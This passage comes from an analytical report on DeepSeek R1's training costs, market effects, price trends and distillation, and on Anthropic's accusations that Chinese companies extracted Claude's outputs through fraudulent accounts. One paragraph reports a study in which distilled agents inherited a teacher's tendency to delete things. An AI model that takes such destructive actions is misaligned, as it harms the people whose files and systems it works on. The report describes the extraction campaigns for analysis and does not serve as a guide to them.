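| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

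In January 2025, Epoch AI found DeepSeek's stated cost for V3 plausible, though some people suspected the company of hiding the true cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days while running at only 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI thought the run should, if anything, have cost less. It also guessed that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave.

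More seriously, the total covers only the training runs that produced the finished models. DeepSeek states in the V3 report that its figure excludes earlier research and the experiments it used to choose its methods and data. The R1 paper mentions preparatory work on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model but gives no cost for it. The total also omits salaries and overhead. These omissions are large because AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which found the same pattern at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

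So it is fairer to compare the $6 million with the cost of other training runs than with the annual budget of OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek still looks cheap. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index that computing cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But GPT-4 was nearly two years older than R1, and training methods had improved in the meantime. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 itself took ten times as much computation as R1.

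DeepSeek also benefited from following OpenAI, which had already shown that reasoning models worked. Several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computation. Whether DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of American models is disputed. Epoch AI says that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. If followers can avoid much of that cost, they can charge prices too low to cover the original research. Their training budgets would then understate the threat they pose to the leaders.

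### Nvidia's fall and the chip sales that followed

The main market reaction came several days after R1's release, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Between the close on Friday, January 24, and the close on Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about demand for chips. Nvidia's share price depended on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying enormous numbers of chips. If DeepSeek could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the usual cost, its rivals might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers did well by comparison. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, which makes sense if investors expected cheaper AI to save these companies money, although Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet,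 Google's parent company, fell 4.2%.

Taboga warns against attributing all of this to R1, because companies were also reporting earnings at the time. The share prices are also weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies of most concern here, because neither was publicly traded.

Chip sales kept growing even as developers got more work out of each chip. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, according to Taboga. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

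Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper, so people use more of it. This is plausible, but we can't tell from sales figures how much of the growth came from lower prices. Companies were also finding new uses for AI, and chip sales might have grown just as fast without R1. Either way, the fear behind the sell-off looks wrong so far.

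On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also rose, from 0.34 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, although their share of all tokens fell from 64% to 23%.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

One sell-off is a poor guide to what investors think of open-weight models in general. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for a pattern across 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. The study mainly concerns US government bond yields, the annual returns investors get for lending to the government. Yields can rise when investors expect faster economic growth or more borrowing.

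For each release, Björkegren took the 15 trading days before and after the announcement, estimated how much yields moved on each day relative to their trend, and added up the daily movements. When the periods around two releases overlapped, the method divided the movement between them. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

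The gap between open and closed releases is better supported than the rise after open releases, which Björkegren couldn't distinguish from the ordinary trend in some tests. The gap appeared over both longer and shorter periods and didn't depend on any single release, so R1 alone can't explain it. Neither the model's ability nor its distance from the frontier explained the gap, and Chinese open models had about the same effect as others.

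It isn't clear why this happens. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies invest in AI, which would increase borrowing, but also that developers may have released open and closed models at systematically different times. The results for shares are more relevant to whether open models hurt the leading developers, but they are inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the estimates were imprecise. Over the full period, the difference for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Nvidia's fall that Monday therefore doesn't seem to be part of a regular pattern.

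### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

R1 was one large step in a long decline in the price of a given ability. Researchers measure this decline by tracking the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. The newest estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, 2026), is that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that a $50,000 car getting cheaper at this rate would cost $296 after two years. They estimate that the cost is falling four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did.

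In individual cases, the price can fall much faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for 0.04 cents a question. That is an 80-fold fall per year.

Prices fall at very different rates depending on the task and the score required. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate research in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

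There is some reason to doubt the high figures from the earlier analysis. It left out reasoning models, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI said its own analysis wasn't ideal evidence and instead gave a very rough estimate of a 5- to 10-fold price decline each year. Cheap models that do well on a benchmark can also be less reliable on other tasks, in which case the benchmark comparison overstates their savings.

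Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. The chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which leaves almost a nine-fold annual improvement for everything else. Developers have learned to fit the same ability into smaller models, often by distillation, to get answers with shorter reasoning traces, and to write better software for running the models. Thinner profit margins could also have lowered prices, as they probably did with R1, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence in an earlier analysis that they caused the wider trend.

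Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from more than 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) similarly finds that token prices took 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The difference is probably because Roodman follows the cheapest model at a given score, while Zhu and Du follow prices across the market, including those of models that a careful buyer would avoid. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu removed those that might have leaked into the models' training data, the index changed by 0.49 log points a year.

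Zhu also found that the prices of individual models fell by only about 10% a year, so a company that keeps using the same model gets almost none of the savings. To benefit, it has to switch to a newer, cheaper model, and while testing alternatives it may well consider one from another developer.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) sees the falling cost as a reason to worry less about open models, because the leading developers' own models are also becoming much cheaper at any given level of performance. Luna, for example, is an OpenAI model. This is good evidence that open-weight developers aren't the only ones who can make cheap models, but lower prices can still reduce a developer's revenue. If an ability earns a developer $100 million this year and its price falls 13-fold, the same volume of work will bring in less than $8 million next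 year. To keep its revenue up, the developer has to sell far more of it or find something new that customers will pay for.

### Why the bill can still rise

So far, the leading developers have kept finding something new to offer, and the list prices of their best models have fallen far less than the price of a fixed ability. Epoch AI averages input and output prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token. This gives $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024. By the same calculation, o1-preview cost $26.25 that September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $10 for input and $50 for output, cost $20 in July 2026. The price of the best models had fallen by less than half in over three years and was well above where it had been in mid-2024.

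The best models also tend to use more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress relies heavily on letting models write more before they answer, which makes them expensive to use because the developer pays for those tokens every time. Epoch AI replied that the expense is temporary for any given task. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Both can be right, because each task soon becomes cheap but a customer who always wants the newest ability keeps paying the high initial price.

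Agents increase token use even more. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test, and at each step the model usually has to read the whole record of the job so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 210,000.

The table below shows how this changes the bill for a company that runs 10,000 jobs a month, if the model writes 500 tokens per step. Prices start at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, then fall by 80%.

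| Job | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Tokens per job (input / output) | Cost per job | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | $3.00 / $15.00 | 1,000 / 500 | 1.05 cents | $105 |
| One answer after the price cut | $0.60 / $3.00 | 1,000 / 500 | 0.21 cents | $21 |
| 20-step agent after the price cut | $0.60 / $3.00 | 210,000 / 10,000 | 15.6 cents | $1,560 |

The company's bill rises almost 15-fold even though the price of a token falls by 80%. Developers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged about a quarter of the normal input price for such text. With that discount, the agent's monthly bill would be about $705, still nearly seven times the original one. The company does get more for the extra spending, since an agent can finish a job that a single answer can't.

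Something similar seems to have happened across the market. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. This is consistent with Roodman's 13-fold decline, which applies to buyers who want a fixed level of performance and always choose the cheapest way to get it.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. In July 2026, output tokens cost $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same input price. Yet running a standard set of tests cost $3,753 with Opus and $3,443 with Sol, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 likewise had lower token prices than xAI's Grok 4.5 but cost more to test. A newer model with more expensive tokens can also cost less to use. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath,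 a difficult mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but Epoch AI calculated that the total cost was about two thirds lower.

Rising token use lets the leading developers' revenue grow while prices fall, but it also gives their customers a stronger reason to switch to a cheaper model. A company that spends $105 a month on AI has little reason to have an engineer test one. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. If that is roughly right, a company with 100 programmers who each use such a tool for 100 hours a month could save about $95,000 a month by switching.

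## DeepSeek R1 copied into small models: what distillation transfers

DeepSeek made the six small models it released alongside R1 by training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family on text that R1 generated. Because DeepSeek owned R1 and published the method, these models show what distillation can do more clearly than disputed cases in which one company accuses another of copying.

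### From prompts to a trained student

A developer first collects prompts, the questions and tasks that the teacher model will answer. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is now often the hardest part, and that such datasets have reached about a million prompts.

The teacher, an early version of R1, then attempted each reasoning problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts, according to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. It also threw out reasoning traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other work. Most examples included the whole trace, so the average length was about 5,400 tokens.

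Next, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, a process called supervised fine-tuning. If a trace contains the sentence "Let me check whether n can be even," the student uses the text before "even" to assign a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make "even" more likely. After billions of such predictions, the student writes similar steps on new problems.

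Distillation originally meant only training a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, a method Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. If the teacher gives "even" a 70% chance and "odd" 25%, the student learns both numbers, which carry more information than the single word the teacher wrote. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling models through an API don't reveal the information this requires, so a rival can copy only the text. DeepSeek also used only text, even though it owned R1, so its results are a fair guide to what a rival could get from a closed model, provided the rival could see the reasoning traces.

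Developers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its small models to show the effect of distillation alone, but said that adding it could improve the models substantially.

On-policy distillation combines the two methods. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. These scores show the student where a 3,000-token solution went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one score for the whole attempt. The Qwen developers say on-policy distillation takes about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gives better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

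Many developers now use on-policy distillation on their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each subject and then distilled the experts into one. These teachers are usually the same size as the student, and are useful because each has specialized. Standard on-policy distillation uses the teacher's token probabilities, so it is much easier with a model that the developer owns or can download than with a rival's closed model.

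### R1's students, by size

The table shows DeepSeek's scores for R1 and the four Qwen2.5 students, in percent. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last two rows show, for comparison, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without distillation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

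| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
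| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

On AIME, the largest distilled model scored about nine tenths as high as R1, and the smallest scored little more than a third as high. The apparent loss depends on the test, though. On MATH-500, even the 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1, probably because the problems were too easy to separate the models.

The smallest distilled model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics competition, but much lower on science and programming. About three quarters of the training examples were mathematics or code, so a buyer who judged these models by their mathematics scores would expect too much of them in other subjects.

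The 32-billion-parameter student also saves less than its size suggests. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student does nearly as much arithmetic per token. It mainly saves memory, which determines the minimum number of chips needed to run the model. The 7-billion-parameter student does far less arithmetic but loses much more of R1's ability.

For a company with little money, the most important result is that distillation improved a small model more than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained on text written by R1 scored 72.6%. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had gained little from reinforcement learning because they began to repeat themselves as their answers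 grew longer. It seems that small models can learn to reproduce long chains of reasoning that they have trouble discovering themselves.

### What reasoning traces changed

Copying looked much less useful in 2023, when *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* studied open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The models picked up its style and followed instructions better, but they improved little in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Crowd workers struggled to notice these weaknesses, so the imitations looked better than they were. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model.

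The small models trained on R1's outputs improved greatly at programming and problem solving, where the earlier imitators had failed. Reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, are a large part of the reason. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers to grade-school math problems, with and without these traces. The model solved 0.8% of the test problems before this training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models.

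A student model can learn almost nothing about how to solve the next problem from the answer "42", but a trace gives it hundreds or thousands of small steps to learn from. Some of the gain probably came from the student writing out its working at all, which it may already have been partly able to do. Traces helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the student scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% with traces.

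Better base models helped too. DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics. So the 2023 paper was right that the base matters, but its conclusion that imitation couldn't improve problem solving is out of date. Its finding about facts has held up better. Epoch AI notes that the "mini" models OpenAI distilled from larger ones often do worse on questions that depend on recalling knowledge.

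Because traces are valuable, closed developers have a reason to hide them. Several now show users only a summary. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries still help a student model, but less than full traces do.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's unwanted behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from a teacher that tended to delete things. Students with 8 billion parameters then chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the baseline, although their rate varied from 9% to 60% between training runs. A smaller effect appeared in models with 32 billion parameters.

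Safety training may not carry over as reliably. DeepSeek gave R1 a final round of reinforcement learning that partly rewarded harmless answers. The small models did not go through such a round, and neither did the version of R1 that generated their reasoning examples. Any caution the small models have must come from their base models or from the other 200,000 examples.

### How much computing power copying saves

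A student model needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3. The total cost of making a model doesn't fall by as much, because the student starts from a base model that someone has already paid to train.

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a developer reach roughly the same ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. This limit matters because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes that power go four times as far, the follower still has the equivalent of only 40% of the leader's.

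Epoch AI called its evidence patchy, and it is. It rests on three comparisons:

- R1's Qwen students matched other models' scores with several times less initial training on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so sixfold is at best an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
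- GPT-5-mini seems, from its speed, to have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. On some benchmarks the gap is much wider.

One of these comparisons concerns training data and another the size of the finished model, so "several-fold" is an informed guess. It fits the R1 results, in which performance fell only a little with moderate shrinking but a lot when the shrinking was extreme. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

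Followers also save money by skipping experiments the leaders have already run. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released.

### Small mistakes in long tasks

All of these tests consist of separate questions, but customers increasingly pay for agents that work through hundreds of steps. According to a well-known argument, imitation breaks down on such tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* takes this argument from a 2011 paper on imitation learning by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell. A student learns from the situations its teacher got into, but its own mistakes put it in situations the teacher rarely faced. For instance, if the teacher never deleted the wrong file, none of its examples show how to restore it.

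Suppose the student departs from what the teacher would have done with probability *e* at each step. The chance that it stays on course for all *T* steps is (1 − *e*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*.

If *e* is 1%, this is about 10% for a task of 10 steps and 63% for a task of 100. Lowering *e* to 0.1% reduces the 100-step figure to about 10%. A student that seems almost as good as its teacher on short tasks can therefore be much worse on long ones.

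The formula assumes that the chance of a departure is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened before. Treating the result as a failure rate also assumes that a single departure ruins the task. That assumption is often wrong, since the student may have found another good way to do the task or may correct the problem later. If it corrects half of its departures, the chance of at least one uncorrected departure in 100 steps falls from 63% to 39%. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance is about 10%.

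R1's students are evidence against the strongest version of the argument that small errors compound. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. If a student had a 1% chance of departing from R1's reasoning at each token, and every departure ruined the solution, it would almost never finish a solution that long. Yet the largest Qwen student solved 73% of the AIME problems. Most differences in wording do no harm, and R1's traces often show it catching an error and going back. A student trained on those traces can learn to do some of this too.

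Recovering from a mistake is harder when an agent acts on the world, because it may already have changed a file or sent an email. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both help because the student trains on situations its own mistakes produced. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores guide its recovery, while in reinforcement learning it learns which recoveries lead to a good result.

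*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared this approach with imitation on long tasks. The student could consult a stronger model during training but had to work alone in the test. It succeeded 59.8% of the time when training scored its own attempts, and 55.4% when it imitated the responses it had produced with the stronger model's help. The method worked without access to the stronger model's internal probabilities, so in principle a company could use it with a rival's closed model.

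*ActionOPD* (2026) similarly applied on-policy distillation to an agent's decisions instead of its individual tokens, which lets the teacher and student come from different model families. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points on tasks outside their training. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to expect plain copying to do worse on agent work, but they don't protect closed developers from competitors that also train student models on the students' own attempts.

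### Starter or main engine

Commentators largely agree on how distillation works, but they disagree about how much a developer still has to do after its model has learned from the teacher's examples.

Lambert thinks most of the work comes after distillation. He says developers use distillation mainly to give a model its first reasoning habits, which helps most when they enter a field where American companies are far ahead. They then have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning before the model comes close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance. Interconnects adds that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a teacher's text cannot replace.

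Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. They could pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as American companies do, and he thinks the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. He points to R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to its base model with no reasoning examples to start from. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, just below R1's 79.8%.

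R1-Zero is strong evidence that a developer with a large base model can do without a teacher. The evidence is imperfect because DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. Millidge concedes that starting without a teacher's examples is less efficient.

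Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Stratechery argues that distillation has become more valuable as reinforcement learning has grown, because Chinese developers can use frontier models as teachers and avoid building all their practice tasks from scratch. Lambert wrote his article partly to dispute this. He says that Chinese companies couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Anthropic's Fable throughout reinforcement learning, and that the known attempts to use Claude this way were very small.

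American developers now devote more than half of their computing power to reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, an article based on reporting by The Economist. Both sides can cite this trend, because copying saves more money than it used to if the teacher's text can replace some of that training, but otherwise captures a shrinking part of what makes a model good.

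The R1 experiments suggest that how much distillation helps depends on the developer. Training on R1's text improved a 32-billion-parameter model much more than a long course of reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek's own much larger model came close to R1's performance through reinforcement learning without that text. The developer's other resources probably matter too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese developers rely on distillation because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses.

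Estimates of distillation's overall effect are rough. Stenlund reports that Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap might be nearly twice as long without distillation. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily measure the benefit as a time gap. The think tank SCSP is much more alarmed about copying than he is, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* also says that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

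Even a modest contribution from distillation could matter commercially. Stratechery quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who accept that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models but say it shortens "the costly final gap" between a strong base model and a near-frontier system. Closing that gap a few months sooner can affect whether a customer considers a cheap model good enough.

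A follower also may not need the best teacher. According to Lambert, leading open research projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available models as teachers, and a smaller model often teaches better. *ActionOPD* compared two teachers, however, and found that the more capable one produced better students at both sizes. If Lambert's experience is more typical, downloadable models could replace Claude or GPT as teachers for many purposes, and closed developers would gain less from blocking copiers.

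### Approaching the teacher and overtaking it

In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. There are also precedents within American companies for a distilled model outperforming a larger one. Interconnects says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus.

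These students had other advantages besides a teacher's answers. A developer can start from a better base model, combine several teachers or add its own reinforcement learning, and any of these can help the student outperform a particular teacher. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows the effect of size in a small experiment. The teacher was a system that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model many times to solve a problem. A 4-billion-parameter student outperformed this system, but a 1.7-billion-parameter student never matched it, even when the researchers changed the mix of data, trained for longer or adjusted more of the parameters.

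Copying alone gives a student model no examples of things its teacher can't do. DeepSeek concluded from its own results that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has reportedly warned that distillation can bring companies close to the frontier but may not take them past it.

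The teacher's developer also keeps working while the student trains, so a company that relies mainly on copying will tend to stay some months behind. To catch up fully, it has to pay for some of the research and reinforcement learning it avoided by copying, which would raise the costs its low prices have to cover.

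## The copying campaigns against Claude and the defences

DeepSeek owned R1, so it needed no permission to distil R1 into smaller models. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of distillation anywhere. If the accusations are right, frontier developers are unwillingly helping cheap competitors become good enough to take their customers.

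There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies copied from Claude, but much weaker evidence about how much their models gained from it. Some of the US government's claims also don't fit the dates.

### The accusations from February to September 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations on February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its response. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and the grades could serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

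In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

The numbers grew again in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from these counts, with "May to July" taken as 92 days.

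| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals cover different lengths of time, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's two figures overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. If the June letter was complete, Alibaba must have conducted at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges after June 5, at more than three times its earlier pace. But Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba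 by September.

Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime and MiniMax. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax appeared to have set up a reselling service to collect such records.

It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off Claude's answers as their models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, some people who thought a cheap model was good enough were judging Claude's answers. The forwarded requests included passwords and company documents, which may deter buyers from using these companies' own services. Businesses avoid that problem if they run the downloaded weights on their own machines or rent them from an American host.

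On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, took up the accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names six companies, five of which Anthropic also named, and says that they took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The advisory goes further than Anthropic by calling distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

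### China's denial

The Chinese government denies the accusations but defends distillation. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to American threats of sanctions in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said the claims lacked any evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them.

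China responded to the September advisory in similar terms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

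The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because American developers routinely distil models too. But they usually distil their own models, or open ones whose licenses permit it. DeepSeek explicitly allows anyone to train on R1's outputs, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's. None of these official replies addresses Anthropic's more specific claims about accounts and traffic.

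### How good the evidence of copying is

Anthropic said in February that it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other details of the requests. It said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. Some details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

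This is the evidence one would expect if the accusations were true, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because some of that progress comes from copying. The agencies' agreement adds only limited support, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

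The counts are less certain than the basic accusation. The resellers that supply Chinese developers mix their traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic must therefore decide which company was behind each group of requests, and it could be wrong about some. Even so, the copying would be trivial only if the counts were many times too high.

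### The advisory's dates for R1 and V3

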